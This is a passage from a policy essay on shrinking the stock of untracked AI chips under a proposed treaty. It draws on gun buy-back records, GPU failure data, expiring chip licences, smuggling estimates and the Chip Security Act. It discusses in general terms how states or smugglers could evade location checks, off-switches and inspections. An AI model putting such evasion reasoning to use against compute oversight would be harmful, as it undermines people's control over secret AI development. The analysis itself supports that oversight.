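It also shows how much local politics matters. Police in Tasmania, where the massacre happened, thought they had recovered 90% of the banned guns there. In New South Wales and Queensland, where the gun lobby was stronger, the share may have been only 50%.

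Australia recovered guns much more slowly after the first year. By 2015, people had surrendered or police had seized at least a million guns. If about 640,000 came in during the buy-back, the remaining 360,000 or so took nearly two decades to collect. A chip buy-back would probably also produce one large drop in the untracked stock and then much smaller ones, so the first year's result would overstate the loss rate in later years.

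In 2017, Australia held a three-month gun amnesty in which the government paid nothing. The National Firearms and Weapons Policy Working Group's *National Firearms Amnesty 2017 Report* (2017) counts 57,324 guns handed in. The authorities estimated at the time that the country had more than 260,000 illicit guns, so at most 22% of them were handed in. The true share is lower because people could also bring in registered guns they no longer wanted. The organisers didn't expect many guns from criminals and mainly wanted those that owners should have registered or surrendered after 1996.

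More than half of the guns, about 33,000, came in for registration rather than sale or destruction. Among the 743 people who filled in a voluntary survey, 53% gave the chance to register a gun as a reason, 28% mentioned a sense of responsibility, and 11% wanted to avoid charges. A third had owned the gun for less than a year. Nearly half had inherited it or found it in a dead person's estate, so, like new presidents and chief executives, they were dealing with a problem somebody else had left them.

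Canada's recent scheme also offered payment but did worse than Australia's in 1996. The gun-control group PolySeSouvient reports in *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026) that owners declared 67,000 of the 136,000 banned guns the government had planned to buy. About 8,600 of those are in Alberta and Saskatchewan, where provincial laws have kept the scheme from operating. PolySeSouvient says the government hasn't disclosed how many guns it finally collected, but *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (Blacklock's Reporter, 2026) puts the share surrendered at 41%, based on government records.

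Even the number of guns to be collected is in dispute. In *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP*, an appeal from a gun owners' group, Wilson (2026) complains that the government's figure kept changing, from 136,000 to 151,000 and then to 155,000. The 67,000 declared guns are 49% of the lowest figure and 43% of the highest. The organisers of a chip buy-back would have the same problem, because they wouldn't know how many chips were hidden.

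Canadian owners had good reason to wait, because the government has extended the amnesty four times. It now runs until 90 days after the Supreme Court rules on a challenge to the ban, probably in 2027. Many owners also didn't accept that they were doing anything wrong. According to a comment quoted by Blacklock's Reporter, most "did not see themselves or their peers as a major factor" in gun crime. People running a few dozen undeclared chips might well feel that they, too, contribute little to the risk of superintelligence.

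American cities have often bought back guns without banning them. Reuter and Mouzos calculate that a typical scheme with $100,000 to spend at $50 a gun would remove barely 1% of the guns in a city of 250,000 people, and they cite another estimate of at most 2%.

| Scheme | Government payment | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | About A$500 a gun | 40–80% of banned guns |
| Canada, 2026 | Yes | 41% of banned guns |
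| Australia, 2017 | None | At most 22% of illicit guns |
| US cities | Typically $50 a gun | 1–2% of all guns |

Australia's 2017 gun amnesty is probably a closer comparison than its 1996 buy-back for chips still untracked after a first count, because the holders of those chips have already ignored one order to register. Paying them might work better than the amnesty, which offered no money. Chips also lose value as better ones come out, so a business has less reason to keep them than a family has to keep an inherited rifle.

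### Old chips first, and new chips for sale

Buy-backs mostly attract things their owners don't want. Reuter and Mouzos note that American gun buy-backs have taken in many guns of obsolete calibres but few of the pistols that young offenders prefer. Chips would probably follow the same pattern. In the worked example, an offer of $2,000 per chip would bring in the A100s but none of the H100s. Collecting 10,000 A100s would reduce untracked compute by only about 3,200 H100-equivalents.

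Paying holders by computing power would help. At $5,000 per H100-equivalent, a holder would get about $1,600 for an A100 and $5,000 for an H100, so both would be worth selling in the example. A flat $5,000 per chip would also make both worth selling, but the government would pay about three times as much for each A100. The newest chips might stay hidden in either case, because they make the most money for whoever keeps them.

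If the price is high enough to attract those chips, smugglers could profit by buying new chips and selling them straight to the buy-back. MIRI's figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s is roughly $31,000 each, so this could happen if a government paid $40,000. A lower price can also do some harm. Reuter and Mouzos compare a gun buy-back to a price support programme, because anyone thinking of getting a gun knows they can later sell it for a guaranteed minimum price. They add that a buy-back can encourage theft. Even a one-off buy-back can act as price support, since people who have seen one may expect another.

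Governments could reduce this risk by accepting only chips shipped from the factory before the regime began, and checking their serial numbers against archived sales records. They could also lower the payment over time, for example from $5,000 by $1,000 a year, so that nobody gained by waiting. This would work only if holders believed that the government would stick to the schedule. Canada did not stick to the deadlines of its gun amnesty.

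The organisers of a chip buy-back would also have to decide in advance what it covers. The Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) found that officials hadn't expected people to hand in weapons that were already illegal before 1996, or large quantities of spare parts. Officials improvised, and the states paid at least A$7.5 million for items that the law didn't cover, including 22 aircraft cannons. The Audit Office thought a formal risk analysis might have caught the problem earlier. For chips, the organisers would have to decide whether to pay smugglers. Refusing would leave out many of the chips that are most important to recover, while paying would reward smugglers for breaking export controls.

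### What chip-consolidation proposals offer

MIRI's draft treaty has the most detailed published plan for bringing scattered chips together. It aims to put every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of secure sites.

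MIRI's draft would let owners either sell their chips to the government or keep them in a monitored facility, where the chips could still do permitted work such as running existing AI models. It mentions subsidised electricity as an incentive but doesn't give any prices. The subsidy would be fairly small, because an H100 running non-stop uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs roughly $500 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

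The chance to keep using the chips legally is probably worth more to holders than free electricity. A holder who registers can rent chips out openly, get them repaired and stop worrying about inspectors. The 2017 amnesty suggests that many people would register, since more than half of the guns brought in were for registration. Registration would not reduce the world's total stock of chips, so it is better suited to a plan for supervising chips than to one for reducing their number.

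MIRI expects these programmes to be very useful within each country, especially for finding clusters of about 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. It expects them to be much less useful for assuring foreign governments, and doesn't rely on them at all to find domestic clusters of 10,000 or more. It also suggests sting operations, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers of unmonitored chips. Stings would make a buy-back more attractive, because holders couldn't be sure that a private buyer wasn't an undercover official.

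Plan A would also restrict private sales. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that companies buying AI chips would have to register, accept inspections and get government permission to resell. Someone with untracked chips then couldn't sell them legally without first coming forward. The proposal to buy chips back came from readers in the debate over Plan A.

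### Why a government would not sell, and its staff might

These offers would do little to persuade a government that had hidden chips on purpose. The 500,000 H100-equivalents in the covert project that the AI Futures Project describes would fetch $2.5 billion at $5,000 each. No major power would give up what it saw as a chance of military dominance for that amount, and a higher price would make little difference. The government would also have to admit to breaking the treaty to collect the money.

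Governments sometimes accept money for dangerous things they no longer want. Between 1993 and 2013, the United States bought 500 tonnes of Russian bomb-grade uranium, diluted for use in power stations, for about $17 billion, though Russia kept thousands of warheads. Albania found 16 tonnes of chemical weapons in an old bunker, left over from its communist dictatorship, and declared them in 2003. The United States paid for most of their destruction. A treaty on chips could make it easier for governments to admit to hidden stocks by letting them correct their declarations without punishment, at least after a change of leader. Payment would be a small incentive for a government that already wanted to get rid of its chips.

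The people who work at a secret site don't share in its strategic value. An engineer earning $60,000 a year could nearly double that year's income by stealing ten H100s and selling them for $5,000 each. Losing ten chips would hardly matter to a project with thousands, but inspectors could use the serial numbers to find the rest of the shipment.

Inspectors could buy hidden chips without asking who the seller was. American gun buy-backs usually promise anonymity, since people with illegal guns are otherwise unlikely to come. Among the guns handed in anonymously during Australia's 2017 amnesty, police found 154 that owners had reported stolen and 397 listed as missing. An engineer in a closed city would still have to get the chips past the guards and out of the country. It would be far safer to memorise a few serial numbers and sell those, if the treaty organisation were willing to pay for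 them.

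## Whether hidden chips wear out

Chips that nobody reports or sells can still break. If most of them broke within a few years, a monitoring regime could shrink the untracked stock just by keeping new chips away from the holders. One reader in the Plan A debate guessed that most GPUs fail after about five years of use. Operators' records suggest that chips last longer, but the records cover only the first few years of a chip's life, in data centers with good cooling and easy access to spare parts.

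### How AI chips fail

*LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs in AI training, gives three causes of permanent faults: defects that factory tests miss, weak spots that fail early in use, and ageing. Early failures usually show up within weeks or months, according to *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on detecting hardware errors. A chip that goes missing after a year of normal use is therefore already past the period when early failures are most likely.

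Chips age in several ways. In electromigration, the current gradually pushes metal atoms along a chip's wires until a wire breaks or touches its neighbour. Other processes slow the transistors or damage the thin insulating layers inside them. Designers leave some spare voltage and speed so that a chip still works correctly after its transistors slow a little.

Engineers often estimate how long a wire will survive electromigration with Black's equation:

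lifetime = A × J^(−n) × exp(E/kT)

J is the current density, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A, n and E depend on the material and the design. For copper wiring, E is typically 0.9 electronvolts, so cooling a chip from 85°C to 65°C makes its wires last more than five times as long.

Temperature changes also do damage. A chip and the materials around it expand by different amounts each time they warm up, which strains the joints between them. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, name this as one reason a server can suddenly lose contact with a GPU.

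Memory is a more common problem than faulty computing circuits. An AI chip comes packaged with stacks of fast memory. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 678 interruptions in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The memory stacks caused 155 of them, and faulty computing circuits caused 50.

GPUs can repair some memory faults themselves by replacing a bad row of memory with a spare one. The spares can run out, and then operators may have to replace the whole GPU. An H100 has no more spare rows than an A100, although the H100s that Cui and colleagues studied had 2.4 times as much memory.

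Power supplies, circuit boards, cables and storage drives fail too. In Meta's job, network switches and cables caused 36 interruptions and storage drives 30, while cooling caused only two. Any of these faults can stop a server whose chips still work.

### Counting crashes and counting dead chips

Most published figures measure interruptions, because a large training run usually stops when one GPU stops. The best-known example is from 2024, when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. GPUs or their memory caused half of them, according to 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*.

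The annual rate is the number of events divided by GPU-years, the number of GPUs times the period in years. Meta's run lasted 16,384 × 54/365, or about 2,424 GPU-years. The 419 interruptions therefore come to 17 per 100 GPUs a year, and the half caused by GPUs or memory to about 9. A GPU that crashes can often be used again immediately, so these rates are not the share of GPUs that fail permanently each year, though people sometimes treat them that way.

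*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the South Korean software company Lablup, covers 55 days of operation of a cluster of 504 Nvidia Blackwell B200 GPUs. The cluster had 17 failures, a rate of 22 per 100 GPUs a year. In ten of the 17, the GPU reported an error code for which the standard remedy is to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. Lablup describes only one GPU that operators had to replace. If there were no others, the replacement rate was about 1.3% a year.

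The best evidence on permanent losses comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, where Cui and colleagues counted both errors and replacements.

| Fleet | Period | What was counted | Number | Per 100 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, up to 16,384 H100s | 54 days | All interruptions | 419 | 17 |
| Meta, up to 16,384 H100s | 54 days | Interruptions due to GPUs or their memory | About 210 | 9 |
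| Lablup, 504 B200s | 55 days | All failures | 17 | 22 |
| Delta, 448 A100s | 895 days | Critical GPU errors | 14,821 | 1,350 |
| Delta, 448 A100s | 895 days | GPUs replaced | 4 | 0.4 |
| Delta, 608 H100s | 146 days | Critical GPU errors | 1,821 | 750 |
| Delta, 608 H100s | 146 days | GPUs replaced | 2 | 0.8 |

Delta replaced only four A100s in two and a half years, all because they would no longer start up. If every critical error had permanently disabled a GPU, Delta would have needed to replace each A100 more than 13 times a year. More than half of the A100 errors were of a type that a bug in a user's program can cause.

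One bad component can also produce many errors. In an earlier version of the Delta study, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found that a single GPU produced 99% of 38,905 memory errors of one kind. At Meta, investigators traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted calculations to seven servers.

Interruption rates depend a lot on how operators run a cluster. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. With eight GPUs in each server, that is about 10 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year, compared with 17 during Llama 3's training. Salpekar and colleagues say faulty GPU computing used to be the main cause of interruptions, and attribute the improvement to fixes for particular faults and quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs.

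Delta's replacement rates are far more relevant to hidden chips, but they are based on only six failed GPUs. If GPUs fail independently, the 95% range for the annual replacement rate is roughly 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Delta's GPUs were also fairly lightly used, with average utilization of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s.

Much larger datasets exist. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) uses records from 10,693 GPUs of the A100's generation, covering more than 7,700 GPU-years. But it studies memory errors, and a count of replaced GPUs from a fleet that size would be much more useful here.

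### From failure rates to half-lives

If a constant fraction of the surviving chips fails each year, the share still working after t years is

exp(−at)

where a is the annual failure rate. The half-life, the time until half of the chips have failed, is ln 2/a, or about 0.69 divided by a. For small values, a is almost the same as the loss rate r from the bookkeeping at the start, as long as nothing except wear removes chips.

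| Annual failure rate | Half-life | Working after 5 years | Working after 10 years | Working after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 86% | 74% | 64% |
| 9% | 8 years | 64% | 41% | 26% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 37% | 14% | 5% |

A 3% rate is at the top of the range for Delta's H100s. The rate would reach 9% only if every GPU or memory fault in the Llama 3 run had destroyed a GPU. The 20% row is close to what you get by counting every interruption as a dead chip, including those caused by software and network cables.

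The reader of Plan A guessed that half of all GPUs fail within five years, which would require a failure rate of about 14% a year. That is more than ten times the rate at which Delta replaced its GPUs. Of 300,000 hidden chips, about 150,000 would still work after five years at the reader's rate, and about 285,000 at 1% a year.

Wear could still shrink the hidden stock if failures increase sharply with age. At a constant failure rate of 0.4% a year, half the chips would still work after 173 years, which is surely wrong for devices whose wires and solder age. Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020 and the H100 in late 2022, so nobody has seen how either behaves after ten years.

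The Titan supercomputer in Tennessee ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs for most of the 2010s. Its operators had to carry out three large rounds of repairs on them, including one on the circuit boards, and GPUs with worse cooling failed more often. Few people would have predicted these problems from Titan's first year.

Suppose, for illustration, that chips fail at 1% a year for five years, then at 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16% in the next five. The rates add up to 55%, so exp(−0.55), or about 58%, of the chips still work after ten years. Someone who extrapolated the rate from the first five years would have predicted 90%. A regime that lasted until 2040 would benefit from this kind of ageing mostly in its later years.

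### Repairs, spare parts and light use

Owners of registered chips can send broken ones back to the manufacturer for replacement, but a hidden holder usually can't. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, where many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. That doesn't mean IBM lost a quarter to a half of its chips each year, but a holder with no access to vendors might have lost the use of many of them.

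How much this affects a holder depends on which parts are missing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a holder has 1,000 servers with eight chips each, and that 1% of the chips and 5% of the server boards fail each year. If a server stops when any of these parts fails, each server has a failure rate of 13% a year, and without repairs 27% of the servers are still running after ten years.

But by then about 90% of the chips and 61% of the boards still work individually. By moving parts between servers, the holder could keep about 610 servers running, or about 900 with new boards. Tracking spare boards as well as chips could therefore make a real difference to how quickly hidden chips become useless, especially since the boards for large GPUs have few other uses.

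A state is in a much better position than a smuggler to keep hidden chips working, because it can stock up on spares before it signs a treaty and train its own repair staff. Small firms in China were already repairing banned Nvidia chips in 2025. Some repairs are still impractical without the manufacturer, because the memory is packed tightly together with the processor.

A holder cut off from the manufacturer would also miss software fixes. Cui and colleagues think better drivers are part of the reason Delta's H100s had far fewer hardware errors than its A100s. At Meta, a bug in the built-in software of some storage drives left them unable to save data. Software is easier to copy than hardware, so going without updates would probably hurt a hidden project less than going without parts.

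A hidden project could also use chips that a company would discard. Lablup's operators repeatedly took servers out of large training jobs because they had become slow, and three of the cluster's 63 servers accounted for more than half of these removals. A slow server is a problem when 60 machines have to work in step, but it can still run smaller jobs on its own.

Running chips less would make them last longer, but frequent switching on and off may wear them more than steady use at a low temperature, because heating and cooling strain them. Electromigration stops without current, and a chip in cool, dry storage should age very slowly, although connectors can corrode and some cheaper components deteriorate. A government that keeps its chips in reserve for a crisis would therefore lose few of them to wear.

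### Wearing chips out on purpose

The LessWrong reader who listed reasons for a shrinking stock thought that holders might run their chips hard enough to degrade them. Hard use does cause more crashes. Delta's engineers noticed that one common type of GPU failure often occurred under heavy AI workloads, but a reset or reboot fixed it. The evidence that hard use permanently breaks many chips is weaker, partly because GPUs automatically slow down when they get too hot.

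It is also unclear how much a regime would gain if heavy use wore chips out faster. Suppose a chip in constant use has a 5% chance of failing each year, and a chip in use half the time has half that chance. On average, the first would last 20 years and the second 40, but both would do the equivalent of 20 years of full-time work, the first in half the time.

Pushing a chip beyond its normal limits can reduce the total work it does. If a holder gets 10% more speed but doubles the failure rate, the chip lasts ten years on average instead of 20 and does the equivalent of 11 years' normal work, so the holder loses nearly half of its potential output. But the regime exists to prevent secret AI development, and the holder has done more of it in the early years. Running chips this hard would help the regime mainly if the holder needed them again later.

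Insiders could also wear out the equipment by neglecting it. An engineer who disliked a secret project but was afraid to report it might ignore warnings or delay repairs. There is no good evidence on how often this would happen, and managers might well notice. Lablup's monitoring system collects about 750 kinds of measurement from the cluster every 30 seconds, and a server that does worse than its neighbours stands out. Poor cooling would also tend to slow chips before it destroyed them, because GPUs automatically slow down when they get too hot.

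### Chips that expire

Governments could require manufacturers to build chips that stop working unless they have permission to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding security circuits to the next generation of AI chips. Manufacturers could make these circuits with standard components and existing production processes.

Such a switch could enforce a licence that runs out. Each new chip would come with permission to do a certain amount of work, such as a year of constant use. Before the allowance ran out, the owner would ask the regulator for more. The regulator would check that the chip was where it should be, then send a digitally signed licence. The chip would verify the signature with a key built into its circuits, and would stop working without a valid licence.

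Unlike a remote location check, this would work on a chip whose holder never connected it to the internet, because the chip would stop by default. It would also limit the damage from chips that later went missing. If 100,000 chips disappeared with an average of six months' allowance left, they could do 50,000 chip-years of work, as much as 5,000 unrestricted chips running for ten years. If the licence counted work rather than time, though, the holder could store the chips and use the allowance later.

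In a stricter version, chips would permanently disable themselves after a fixed number of hours. This would limit how long any hidden chip could work, but honest owners would have to replace their chips on the same schedule.

None of this would affect hidden chips already sold, because nobody can add circuits to a finished chip. The roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents that a first count might have missed in 2026 would all lack an expiry date. New designs also take years to reach mass production. Licences would therefore do much more to limit later additions to the untracked stock than to shrink the original stock.

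They would also raise the difficult question of who issues the licences, since whoever holds the signing keys could shut down another country's AI industry. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied building them in. A country that makes its own chips could leave the switch out of some of them, and a state with good laboratories might find a way to disable it. Joint control of the factories, as in Plan A, would help prevent countries from leaving the switch out, but not from disabling it later.

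### Broken or merely old

Companies often replace AI chips that still work. Princeton CITP notes that companies usually spread a chip's cost over five or six years in their accounts, although the chip may be competitive for the most demanding work for only one or two. Epoch AI assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years. These figures are poor evidence of physical wear, so they don't show that a hidden stock would wear out within a decade.

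But companies mostly retire chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. Nvidia releases a new generation every 12 to 18 months, and Princeton CITP cites an index on which Blackwell chips are roughly 25 times as efficient as older ones. If that ratio held for a company's own work, one megawatt of new chips would provide as much computing power as about 25 megawatts of old ones. A company that can't get more electricity therefore has a strong reason to throw out chips that still work.

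Nvidia argues that old chips can be put to new uses, such as running finished AI models instead of training new ones. Princeton CITP doubts that enough buyers exist to support the prices assumed in companies' accounts, but it still expects old chips to have some use. The A100 supports that expectation, since customers were still renting A100s in December 2025, five and a half years after the first ones shipped. Most of those chips must have been more than two years old, because A100 sales were already tailing off by September 2023.

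A holder of hidden chips has even less reason to retire a working one, because it may not be able to buy a replacement. The cost of electricity would be trivial for a government that wants the computing power. But if a secret site had a limited electricity supply, its managers might prefer a few new chips to many old ones, if they could get them.

Old chips do become less convenient as AI models grow. A B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, while the A100s at Delta have 40 each. A model that just fits in the memory of eight B200s would need 39 of those A100s, which would spend much of their time passing data between them. A secret project could get around this by using smaller models, but they would be somewhat less capable.

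Obsolescence in the legal market may even help keep hidden chips running. When companies replace working servers by the thousand, their old chips and boards become cheap, and anyone with a hidden stock of the same age could use them as spare parts.

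## Whether new untracked chips replace those that are lost

Leaks, buy-backs and breakdowns remove chips from the untracked stock, but they don't stop new ones from entering. By the bookkeeping at the start, a constant inflow N and loss rate r bring the stock to N/r. With 10,000 new untracked chips a year and a loss rate of 20%, the stock settles at 50,000, or five years of additions, because a chip stays hidden for five years on average. Finding chips faster makes the stock smaller, but it disappears only if the inflow stops.

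A stock that starts at S₀ will after t years have reached

N/r + (S₀ − N/r)(1 − r)^t

The table starts from 300,000 chips, roughly what Plan A's first count might miss today. It compares a loss rate of 20% with one of 3%, which is closer to what wear alone might cause.

| New untracked chips a year | After 10 years, 20% loss rate | Eventually, 20% loss rate | After 10 years, 3% loss rate | Eventually, 3% loss rate |
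|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 0 | 221,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 77,000 | 50,000 | 309,000 | 333,000 |
| 60,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 746,000 | 2,000,000 |

If 10,000 new untracked chips are added each year, the stock falls by three-quarters in ten years at a 20% annual loss rate but grows at a 3% rate.

Untracked compute can keep growing even when the number of untracked chips has levelled off. If 10,000 chips arrive every year and each year's chips are 30% more powerful than the previous year's, untracked compute eventually grows by 30% a year.

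### How many chips get past export controls

The closest evidence on the inflow of untracked chips is the number that smugglers have taken to China since the United States restricted sales in October 2022.

Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025 without naming the source. It is probably Epoch AI, whose median estimate is 466,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, had earlier estimated 452,000, but that figure is in H100-equivalents and corresponds to about 378,000 chips.

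To estimate how many chips leave legitimate sellers, Epoch AI starts with court cases and press investigations covering about 157,000 chips. It reduces this number because some allegations may be false, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have detected about 25% of the total, with a range of 10% to 80%, and bases this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

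Epoch AI estimates resale inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a dealer. The median is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the other method. Blending the two gives Epoch AI's reported estimate of 660,000.

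The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but they aren't fully independent. Several cases appear in both, and both rely heavily on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find.

| Year | Smuggled chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |

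The number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between the two years, but their total compute tripled because roughly half of the 2025 chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

If 480,000 H100-equivalents of untracked compute were added every year and holders lost 20% of their stock a year, the stock would level off at 2.4 million. To lower that level to 50,000, a regime would have to cut the inflow by about 98%.

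Two cases account for nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of alleged chip diversions. Epoch AI attributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents to a case involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and 111,000 to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose chips didn't match its data centers. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors allege that the employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of chips, but in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. Stopping a few operations of this size could greatly reduce the inflow. But large cases are the easiest to notice, so small ones probably make up a larger share of the true total than of the known total.

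In *Covert Compute*, a September report for the research nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched public records for restricted chips. Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data showed another 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 a chip, those shipments would contain around 450 chips. Together, the purchases and shipments amount to roughly 0.1% of Epoch AI's total. Kondi says these counts almost certainly understate the problem, since they include only chips that the documents explicitly mention. They are good evidence that smuggling continues but are little help in estimating its scale.

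### Megaspeed in December 2026

The Megaspeed case gives some idea of how long an inflow can continue after someone becomes suspicious. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. Epoch AI treats the difference of 50,000 as possibly diverted chips, but allows that possibly none went to China.

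Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed diversion further down the supply chain, among "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed, a customer, had smuggled chips. But Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed because staff who checked shipments there got the impression that the company didn't want them to open every box.

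Huang also admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He said he had given her no sensitive information and did not believe she was a spy, but that he hadn't told Nvidia's board or the government about the relationship. Whatever investigators conclude, this is an argument against letting a chip seller decide which of its customers to inspect.

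The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) dates the first US inquiry to 2024 and lists no charges as of 1 December 2026. Singapore says it asked the United States for help in September 2025 and received little. Megaspeed says the allegations are "not supported by verifiable evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026). Nvidia decided to stop selling to Megaspeed about a year after the inquiry began, and other suppliers kept delivering after that.

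### Why smuggling is an imperfect guide to treaty evasion

China's government opposes American export controls, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports its reaction when Congress moved to tighten them in July. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers can advertise online, and American newspapers found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. If Beijing wanted a treaty to work, it could close these businesses and prosecute their customers, which would probably reduce private smuggling a lot. But even a 90% reduction from the 2025 level would leave an inflow of 48,000 H100-equivalents a year, enough to sustain a hidden stock of 240,000 if 20% of it were lost each year.

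A treaty would also change the motive for smuggling. Most Chinese buyers would presumably be happy to get more compute legally. When the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 between April and July 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to drop after the United States lifted the ban. A treaty that let companies buy registered chips would remove much of this demand, but one that tightly limited the number of chips or their uses would create a new reason to avoid the register.

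Not every smuggled chip would be untracked under a treaty. A company in Shanghai that bought restricted H100s may be breaking American rules but no Chinese ones. If a treaty gave it immunity, it might register the chips on the first day.

The smuggling figures could also be too low. They cover only chips that cross into China, whereas under a treaty a chip could go missing in Texas or Malaysia too. And they don't cover a government that signs the treaty and then cheats, with its own police protecting the operation. The evidence from export controls suggests that private inflow under a treaty would be much smaller than today's smuggling, but it is little help in estimating how many chips a state would add to a secret stock.

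### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require American chip exporters to keep better track of their products. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the original version. That version would have given exporters 180 days to add a way to verify their chips' location and required them to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Commerce and Defense departments would also have studied stronger features, which the government could have made compulsory within two years.

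The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department could choose among about four types of check, including "periodic" audits at the customer's site. Rehman rightly notes that a customer can prepare for inspections that come at regular intervals. Random visits or very short notice would avoid this.

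On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Act to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not by 5 December. The same bill would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

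In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives apparently said otherwise in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act and a former physicist who has designed chips, says they told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked about it.

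Other evidence supports Foster's account. Independent experts told Reuters that the technology was readily available. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia had privately demonstrated optional software that does this. Nvidia has since released a tracking program called Fleet Intelligence, and at the end of November 2026 it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the program.

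Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. CSIS estimates that, before administration costs, the software update would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers to check chip locations would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By comparison, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of its less advanced chips in China in one recent quarter.

The critics CSIS cites have better objections. A state that controls its country's networks could interfere with the checks. Cloud companies also don't run all their chips at once, so a chip that stops responding may just be switched off. Huang said that new chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months. If 1% of 20 million registered chips were switched off or in boxes on a given day, inspectors would see 200,000 unresponsive chips, and these could easily hide a real loss of 10,000.

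Nvidia's claim that tracking is feasible is compatible with the critics' claim that a hostile state could defeat it. The Act would be worth having even if it worked only against smugglers, because they account for the inflow that investigators have seen. It would do much less to stop a government from diverting chips.

CSIS also worries that foreign customers will switch to suppliers whose chips don't report to the US government. That would leave more of the world's chips outside any American register. A treaty that covered every major supplier would largely avoid this problem, because customers would have no major supplier outside it to switch to.

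The Act would also leave two large gaps if governments later used it as the basis for a treaty. It applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it wouldn't cover most of the chips that never leave the United States, where most of the world's compute is. And a chip already in a foreign data center might not be covered until someone moved or resold it, so the Act would reduce N but do little about the existing stock.

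### Counting chips at the factory

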